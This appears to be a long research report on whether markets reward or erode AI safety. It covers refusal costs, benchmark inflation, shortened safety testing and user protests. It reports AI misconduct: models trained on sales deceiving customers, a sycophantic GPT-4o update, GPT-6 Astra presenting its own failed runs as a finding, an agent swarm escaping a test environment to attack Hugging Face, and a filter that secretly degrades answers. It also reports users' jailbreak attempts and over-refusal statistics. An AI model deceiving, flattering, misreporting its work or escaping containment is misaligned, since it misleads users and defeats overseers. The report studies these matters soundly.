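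Some results depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18 percent on average. But election disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The evidence that competing for an audience increases deception is therefore strongest for sales.

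El and Zou also tested whether the simulated sales gains held with human participants. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama's product description 56.2 percent of the time, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The participants did not buy or use the products. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and the seller's reputation may suffer, as Klein and Leffler's account of brand names predicts. A company that trains its model on sales figures alone could miss those later effects.

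When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They note that no comparable restriction applied to sales or social media engagement.

### Paying to spare a stranger

None of these experiments tests whether buyers would give something up to protect people they don't know. Economists have studied that question in laboratory markets unrelated to AI. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals already due to be killed, and a participant who refused the money saved one.

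When people decided alone, about 46 percent accepted €10 to let a mouse die. Other participants traded as buyers and sellers. Each seller controlled a mouse's fate, and if the seller agreed on a price with a buyer, the two shared €20 and the mouse died. About 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and the figure was about 76 percent in a market with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken moral restraint, perhaps because traders share the guilt and see others doing the same.

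Later research casts doubt on how much of this effect comes from markets. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that people's restraint also declined when they faced the same decision repeatedly on their own, and they attribute the decline to repetition rather than trading. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), by Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues, combined 45 experimental designs with more than 18,000 participants and found that, on average, competition made behaviour only slightly less moral.

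The experiment closest to a choice between AI products is in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao. Sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a third participant or a harmless one that cost more to make. Many buyers paid extra for the harmless product, and it kept a share of the market even when competition between sellers increased or buyers had less information. Participants in Switzerland chose it more often than participants in China. In both countries, people showed less concern for others in the market than when making similar choices outside it.

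This contradicts the assumption that buyers care only about their own costs. In the earlier invented example, a business gained $15 by dropping a safeguard that had prevented $45 of harm to outsiders. The business would keep the safeguard if it gave harm to outsiders more than a third of the weight it gave its own losses. The laboratory results suggest that some buyers care that much, and that the share who do varies from place to place.

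It was probably easier to be considerate in the laboratory markets because the harm was certain, the buyer knew which product caused it, and one purchase was enough to prevent it. A business choosing an AI model faces a small and uncertain chance that someone else will misuse the product, and its purchase may not change that chance. The employee who chooses the model may also have a budget to keep to and no authority to spend the firm's money on protecting strangers.

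A direct test for AI would offer buyers two models that differ only in a safeguard, charge them real money for the safer one, and make a third person bear a real loss if the safeguard is missing. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest, since a participant's preference could determine which chatbot they used later. But the versions cost the same and differed in flattery rather than protection for anyone else.

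## What chat logs and user votes show about refusals

Chat logs and votes record how people respond when a model refuses their own requests, whereas most experiments use requests that researchers chose. In the logs, a refusal often makes users less likely to continue the conversation, though not with every model. When people vote between two responses, they strongly prefer answers over refusals.

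Counting the people who leave after a refusal can exaggerate how many left because of it. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who send those requests tend to stop early even when they get an answer. Among users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, the share who continued was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked.

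### How RAW separates the refusal from the request

Kireyev's method, RAW ("refusal aversion in the wild"), relies on randomness in how language models choose words. When several people send a model nearly the same request, chance partly decides who gets a refusal, much as in an experiment.

Kireyev used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where visitors tried various models in 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and its conversations extend to mid-2025. The method has four steps:

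1. A language model labels the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not. Refusals can cite safety, company policy or a lack of ability.
2. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message. Any message counts, even an empty one.
3. Software converts the user's request into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and adds a score for how risky it looks. Kireyev drops requests with a risk score of 0.01 or less, which models seldom refuse.
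4. Statistical models use these numbers to estimate how likely a refusal was, and how likely the user was to continue after an answer. RAW then compares what refused users did with what similar users did after an answer.

The result is the average effect of refusals on the people who received them, which may differ from the effect on a typical user.

In ten WildChat conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received an identical request for the synopsis of an invented episode of *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once.

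Kireyev traces one of the refusals and the single answer. After the refusal, the user left. The statistical model had put the chance of that user continuing after an answer at 29.3 percent, so the outcome was 0.293 below expectation. The user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted 37.1 percent chance of continuing. A refusal can't explain that second departure, so RAW treats it as a sign that its predictions were too high and corrects for it:

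- refused conversation: −0.293 / 0.163 ≈ −1.8
- answered conversation: +0.371 × (0.497 / 0.503) / 0.163 ≈ +2.2

Here 0.163 is the share of conversations in this set that began with a refusal, and 0.497 is the estimated chance of a refusal in the answered conversation. These contributions average −0.134 over all 36,410 conversations, so a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 13.4 percentage points.

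Some of those users may have started over in a new conversation. About 93 percent of the conversations in this set came from internet addresses that appear in it more than once, and some people submitted the same request repeatedly. If someone gets a refusal, opens a new conversation and pastes the request again, RAW counts the first conversation as abandoned. It may therefore overstate how often refusals drive users away.

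### What refusals cost in re-engagement

Kireyev analysed 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, of which 13 gave precise enough estimates. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced re-engagement by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. Kireyev's checks for labelling errors also imply how many of the refused users would have continued after an answer:

| Model and conversations | Would have continued after an answer | Points lost to a refusal (95% interval) | Proportional loss |
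|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, risky requests | 34% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version, risky requests | 28% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 30% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version, risky requests | 31% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat traffic | 18% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 30% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) | 24% |
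| GPT-4o, risky requests | 10% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) | 29% |

In these seven cases, refusing a request instead of answering it reduced the number of users who continued the conversation by between a quarter and a half. The drop for GPT-4o on risky requests looks small in percentage points mainly because few of those users would have continued even after an answer.

The other six combinations showed no distinguishable effect, but refusals may still have reduced engagement in some of them. For GPT-4o mini on risky requests, the interval runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so a large loss remains possible. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model, is much more precise and is close to zero. However, only 1 or 2 percent of its refused users would have continued after an answer, so refusals had little room to reduce engagement.

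Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different automatic method of identifying refusals. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo remained large, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The penalty for refusing also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points in the collection of risky requests, though both came from the same site in overlapping months. Both public collections attract enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev advises companies to measure their own users instead of relying on these figures.

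A company can learn little from RAW about requests that its model always refuses, because RAW needs cases where the model answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of risky requests, and the RAW estimate for it was too imprecise to use. The results therefore mostly concern requests that a model handles inconsistently. Losing users over those requests is weak evidence of the commercial cost of consistently refusing dangerous ones.

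### When a refusal seems to increase engagement

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model with a clearly positive estimate, a gain of 8.2 points, although its interval runs from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 22.2. Kireyev used another language model to help read the messages users sent after a refusal. Of the messages that contained any text, 78 percent repeated the request or tried harder to get it through. Some used jailbreak tactics, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. These appeared in about 17 percent of messages after a refusal, compared with about 5 percent after an answer.

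Another 41 percent of all follow-up messages were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was indistinguishable from zero. The extra engagement came mostly from persistent users trying to get past the safeguard.

Continuing a conversation is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction. Most follow-up messages after refusals by the other models were also retries or jailbreak attempts, so RAW may understate how much a refusal reduces satisfied use. It also does not track cancellations.

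*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), however, examined samples from the same two collections and found that people gave feedback mostly about unsatisfactory answers and less often about refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of the sampled LMSYS responses and less than 1 percent of the WildChat ones. Refusals can be damaging when they happen even if they cause only a small share of all dissatisfaction. Users who leave silently also give no feedback, and RAW was designed to detect these departures.

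### Votes between two responses

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a request, read responses from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the information or ability to help. He also counted ethical disclaimers, which raise a concern in a response that still attempts the task.

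| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When users compared a refusal with a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4 percent of votes and technical refusals 13 percent. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of each response and how closely it matched the request, ethical refusals reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and technical refusals by 21. People may resent a moral judgement more than an admission of ignorance, but the votes don't record their reasons.

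Ethical refusals won somewhat more often when they were longer or addressed the specific request. This fits controlled experiments in which people rated explained refusals higher. Ethical disclaimers did about as well as normal answers overall, but they won only 27 percent of votes against normal answers, so some of their success came from being compared with refusals.

Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool to check whether the refused requests were dangerous. It flagged only 30 percent of the requests that drew ethical refusals. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, which suggests that many refusals were unnecessary. But the tool covers a limited set of categories and can miss harmful requests, so its results cannot show how many refusals were justified.

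Users voted for refusals of flagged requests only slightly more often than for other refusals, 11 percent of the time compared with 7 percent. The difference may not reflect approval, because the other model probably refused flagged requests more often too, leaving the voter without an answer to prefer.

Votes are a stricter test of how users react to refusals than conversations are, because a voter can compare a refusal with another model's answer. Someone with only one chatbot open may accept a refusal and move on to another question. A voter is more like a customer comparing suppliers, but voting is free and doesn't commit anyone to using the model they choose.

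Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, nevertheless used votes from the site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect market shares. In their model, proprietary systems give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. Uniform moderation rules could remove that advantage and concentrate the market further. The earlier argument about permissive suppliers depends on such a niche. These votes suggest it exists, but they don't show how much anyone would pay to use it.

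### How far the results apply to newer models

These results describe how people responded to older systems. Pasch's votes date from before 2025, and the newest model in Kireyev's data is from April 2025. Models have since changed how often and how they refuse. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce encyclopedia text on contentious subjects. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, and refusal rates sometimes changed without announcement.

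OpenAI also changed its training method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse unsafe requests, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained to keep its output safe while helping where it can. Some users who would once have been refused outright may now get a partial answer, and others a fallback response. A yes-or-no label for refusals does not record either drawback, so a lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean that safeguards bother customers less.

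### What a provider would learn from these signals

If a company trained a model on users' votes without a separate measure of safety, the model would learn to refuse less, including when a refusal was justified. In Pasch's data, even refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won.

Meta's researchers encountered this problem with a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses users would give a heart emoji. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a response that turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped.

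Han and colleagues then trained chatbots to score well on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Including safety limited the influence of user feedback but did not remove it. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version that put none. Its safety and helpfulness scores fell, and its tone became noticeably bubblier. A version with a third of that weight gained 9.7 percent more hearts and lost less helpfulness, but its safety score fell about as much as the first version's.

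Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has also trained directly on whether people keep talking (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). In one version, a reward model learned to predict whether the user would reply, and the chatbot drafted several responses and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, the approach increased average conversation length by up to 70 percent and the number of users who came back by more than 30 percent. Irvine and colleagues did not measure refusals, but in the seven cases where Kireyev found a loss, this kind of selection would favour an answer over a refusal.

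Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two language models judge the same Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31 percent of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 27 percent with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8 percent among human voters. Part of that gap arises because AI judges declare fewer ties, but it remains wide when ties are excluded. For every 100 losses, ethical refusals had 16 wins among human voters, 62 with GPT-4o and 46 with Llama. Pasch attributes the difference to the AI judges' safety training. A company could therefore conclude that its model refuses too much or about the right amount, depending on whether it relies on user votes or AI judges.

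## Benchmarks, buyer surveys and the speed of releases

Buyers value capability, and some AI companies have shortened their safety tests, but there is little direct evidence that buyers' preferences caused the shorter tests. A popular explanation of hurried releases links the two through benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. In this account, customers move to the company that tops a benchmark, and its rivals cut their safety testing short to win them back. People inside the companies mostly blame rivals for the hurry.

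### What business buyers say they want

In an online poll, Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, 70 participants named what mattered most to them "aside from cost":

| Top priority | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance and accuracy | 36% |
| Integration capability | 29% |
| Data privacy and security features | 23% |
| Scalability | 7% |
| A history of AI development | 4% |
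| Other | 1% |

The top two answers differ by only about five respondents, so chance could explain their order. The poll also didn't list preventing misuse or protecting outsiders as possible answers.

Survey wording affects how important privacy looks. The analyst firm Futurum let buyers choose several criteria for selecting an AI vendor. Expertise came first, but data handling and privacy controls were close behind at 51 percent, ahead of price at 45 percent. Privacy may be a requirement for many buyers but the deciding factor for fewer.

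Concern about security also seems to be growing. Lucidworks, which sells search software, surveyed 1,600 executives and others who set AI strategy, according to MediaPost's *Data Shows Accuracy And Security Are Major AI-Related Concerns*. In 2025, 58 percent of companies called data security a major concern, up from 17 percent in 2023. Worries about cost and the accuracy of answers grew even faster. Lucidworks has an interest in such findings, but research firms describe similar caution. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, which covers business purchases in general, describes buyers who want proof before they commit.

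All these concerns are about protecting the buyer. That fits the economic prediction that customers will pay to avoid data leaks and bad advice, but it doesn't show whether they would pay to protect strangers.

Sellers may underestimate the demand for AI security and risk controls. Adrian Lee (2026) reports in Gartner's *AI Vendor Race* that heads of technology companies rank AI security and risk last among their urgent strategic priorities. Lee argues that better controls would help these companies close sales faster because buyers would have fewer objections.

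### What buyers do

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked how many tokens each model there processed. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text.

Customers switched to new models quickly. The ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of tokens that month, up from about 30 percent in September. None of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year.

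Larger firms seem to switch less. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 percent of enterprise teams changed provider within a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Both figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where customers are probably more established than on OpenRouter. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model.

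OpenRouter probably overstates how mobile customers are. It attracts start-ups, and it lets a developer change models without integrating a new supplier's system.

New models also take many of their users from the same company's older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Anthropic also charged about the same for successive versions, so customers who upgraded brought in little extra revenue per token. A company may therefore lose little revenue from a short delay if no rival gets ahead.

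Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $100 million a month from its current model and would earn $105 million from a new one. Two months of extra safety testing would cost it $10 million in lost sales. If a rival's launch during those two months took 10 percent of its customers for a year, it would lose another $120 million. The larger loss would occur only if a rival were ready to launch and customers were willing to leave. Enterprise customers seldom change provider, so losing a tenth of them in two months would be exceptional, but several shifts on OpenRouter in 2025 were larger than that.

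The gains from a launch also come early. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a preliminary study of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model grows quickly, then levels off within weeks. That gives companies a reason to care about when they launch, even if the model stays on sale for a year.

However, most customers don't buy the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues used an index of benchmark results on which the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7. Half of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.44 or less, and 90 percent from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted as fast and cheap, was one of the year's most successful launches.

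Some customers prefer a stable model to a new one. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after its successor was released, and people using AI for marketing or trivia were slow to adopt the newest version of their preferred model. A business that has built and tested a product around one version may have to repeat that work for the next, which makes frequent releases less valuable to it.

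Customers care how fast a model responds. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model, which anyone can download and run. Doubling the wait for the first token was associated with about 9 percent less usage, and a 10 percent higher price with about 10 percent less. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, so these figures partly reflect its rules for choosing. A safety classifier that checks each request before the model answers adds to the wait, so it could reduce a provider's usage even if it never blocked anything.

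These estimates do not cover safeguards. OpenRouter lists each host's data-retention policy, so researchers could compare demand for the same model with and without zero data retention. This would separate the effect of one safeguard on demand from the effect of differences in capability, which is not possible with ordinary sales figures.

### How much a benchmark score reveals

Buyers pay more for models with higher benchmark scores. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that one extra point on the benchmark index, measured here on a 100-point scale, was associated with a price about 4 percent higher. However, the index alone accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in prices.

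Whether a model was open mattered much more. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Most customers were evidently paying for something the index didn't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest it could be other aspects of quality, brand reputation, privacy or customer support.

Companies can also inflate their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which publishes a ranking of models, let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10.

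A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score will tend to get a higher score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If such errors are independent, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 21 points on average through luck.

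Submitting versions that really differ gives a company a wider range of scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Their simulations are harder to interpret, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

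Training on Arena data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Since Arena voters rarely prefer refusals, a company that chooses the version with the most votes may also get one that refuses less, though Singh and colleagues did not test for this.

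Companies also feature other benchmarks when they launch models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room to distinguish the next model. By publishing the cybersecurity score, OpenAI also advertised an ability that safeguards have to control. GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI rated "critical", according to Fortune (2026).

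The benchmark scores companies publish at launch are often hard to compare. In one week in September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models. Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores seemed to put Meta's model ahead of GPT-6 at programming tasks, but he doubted this ranking because companies had disclosed so little about how they ran the tests.

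Careful benchmarks can also mislead a buyer about how well a model will do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the same standard as its employees' work.

| Models and test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, overall index | 166 | 164 |
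| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, software engineering index | 164 | 167 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, Epoch's own tasks | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, Epoch's own tasks | 65% | 82% |

The index figures come from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee). The newer pair of models also roughly tied on the overall index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a 17-point gap between them on Epoch's tasks. No model met the standard for employees.

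Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work scoring 65 percent still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch's tasks reflect the needs of one research organisation, so other buyers might rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three earlier benchmarks of this kind and found their tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

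A business that tries models on its own work has little reason to switch because another model scores slightly higher on a benchmark. Journalists and investors can't easily run such trials. Benchmark scores may therefore affect a company's publicity and fundraising more than its sales to experienced customers. If so, some of the pressure that people attribute to buyers would come from investors.

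### Shorter tests and late safety documents

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of its latest models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, and the tests had also become less thorough. One current tester says in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that growing risks called for more caution.

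The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because a company can automate tests and reuse what it learned from earlier models. But better tools would not explain why people involved in the work found it less thorough.

OpenAI's reported motive was to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Customers may still have mattered indirectly, since a rival's early release is a threat mainly if customers or investors respond to it. City AM put OpenAI's value at $300 billion. That valuation gave investors reason to expect fast growth, but it is only circumstantial evidence of pressure from them.

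Safety documents have also arrived late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first version was an experimental release meant to gather feedback. This shows that Google wanted feedback before it had published its safety results, but not that users demanded early access. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late or missing document does not prove that the tests were late or missing, but it keeps customers from considering the results when they choose a model.

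The cluster of launches in September 2026 looks like what race models predict, but companies can also release together because one held back a finished model until a rival released one. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know when each company had planned to finish testing and whether it changed the date.

### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those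 reports.

Anthropic's public explanations focused on rivals and governments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

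Customers do not appear in this argument, but it partly depends on them. A company that stopped releasing models would lose sales, and so lose some of the money that pays for its research. Investors might also hesitate to fund a company that had promised to stop at some unknown point. Customers could therefore have made the old commitment expensive to keep without ever objecting to it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says they had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements seemed to distort the company's safety work. That timing does not suggest a response to one complaint or one rival's launch. Anthropic also presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

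Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. He thought that attributing the policy revision to competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. The revision removed a promise that might have forced a delay later, when the commercial cost of delay could be much higher. It is not evidence that Anthropic later tested any particular model less.

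Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Gan's model of a race somewhat supports this view, because when one company in the model slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. But competing companies benefit from saying that restraint is impossible, so their statements are weak evidence that it is.

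### Models held back or released in stages

Commercial pressure has not prevented every delay, at least after a visible and embarrassing failure. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response. GPT-6 Astra still went on sale within weeks of the attack.

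Governments can also slow a release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If all the leading companies face the same wait, none has to fear losing customers to a rival because of it. A voluntary framework gives less reassurance, because a company that takes part can't be sure that its rivals will.

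Releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, lets a company serve some customers while limiting the risk from others. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but not to study misuse that develops over weeks.

Staged release can also suit the most demanding buyers. The organisations that get a model first gain an advantage over their competitors, and the provider can start earning from them before the model is ready for everyone else. A company that holds a model back from the public may therefore still be responding to customers who want it quickly.

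## Consumer protests that changed AI models

Public complaints have led AI companies to withdraw an update, bring back a retired model and retrain a filter, sometimes within days. The people complaining wanted different things, and some wanted the company to be stricter. In some cases the company had already planned the change.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

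OpenAI had trained the model with a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside existing signals such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal carries 15 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at about 0.76 to 0.72. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.71. Two changes that each added 15 percent would therefore look harmless in separate tests but favor the flattering answer when combined. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone.

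OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

Other users soon complained that the model had become too flattering, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

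Restoring the earlier version removed the new behaviour, but OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of how sycophantic either version was. The more lasting result was a change to the launch process. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

User feedback therefore helped cause the problem that user complaints later helped end. The feedback and complaints may have come from different people, or from the same people at different times, since flattery can be pleasant at first and tiresome after a few days. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

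### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped letting ChatGPT users choose older models, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of objectors. Some had lost a model their work depended on, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality. One wrote on Reddit that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes.

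GPT-5 came out on a Thursday. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4o would return, and he called its sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. OpenAI had said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so bringing back GPT-4o restored access to a model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. Some of the users most attached to it may also have been the most vulnerable. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. People choose which chats to post, and these went back to May 2023, so the analysis can't show how common the problem was or whether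 GPT-4o was worse than other models. Removing a model abruptly also carries a risk for people who rely on it for emotional support.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's following, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If about one user in 12 paid, as in December 2026, 0.1 percent of all users would be about 1.2 percent of those who could choose it. The figure is probably also low because most people use whatever model a product offers by default.

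Although the protesters lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI said their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer "preachy" responses, and said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. It had introduced software in most markets that estimates whether a user is under 18. This software would let OpenAI loosen restrictions for adults but not for children, provided the estimates were accurate.

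### Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new filters. Most of them passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. But Anthropic designed one filter to secretly make Fable 5's answers less useful when someone wanted help developing advanced language models, for example with building the infrastructure to train them.

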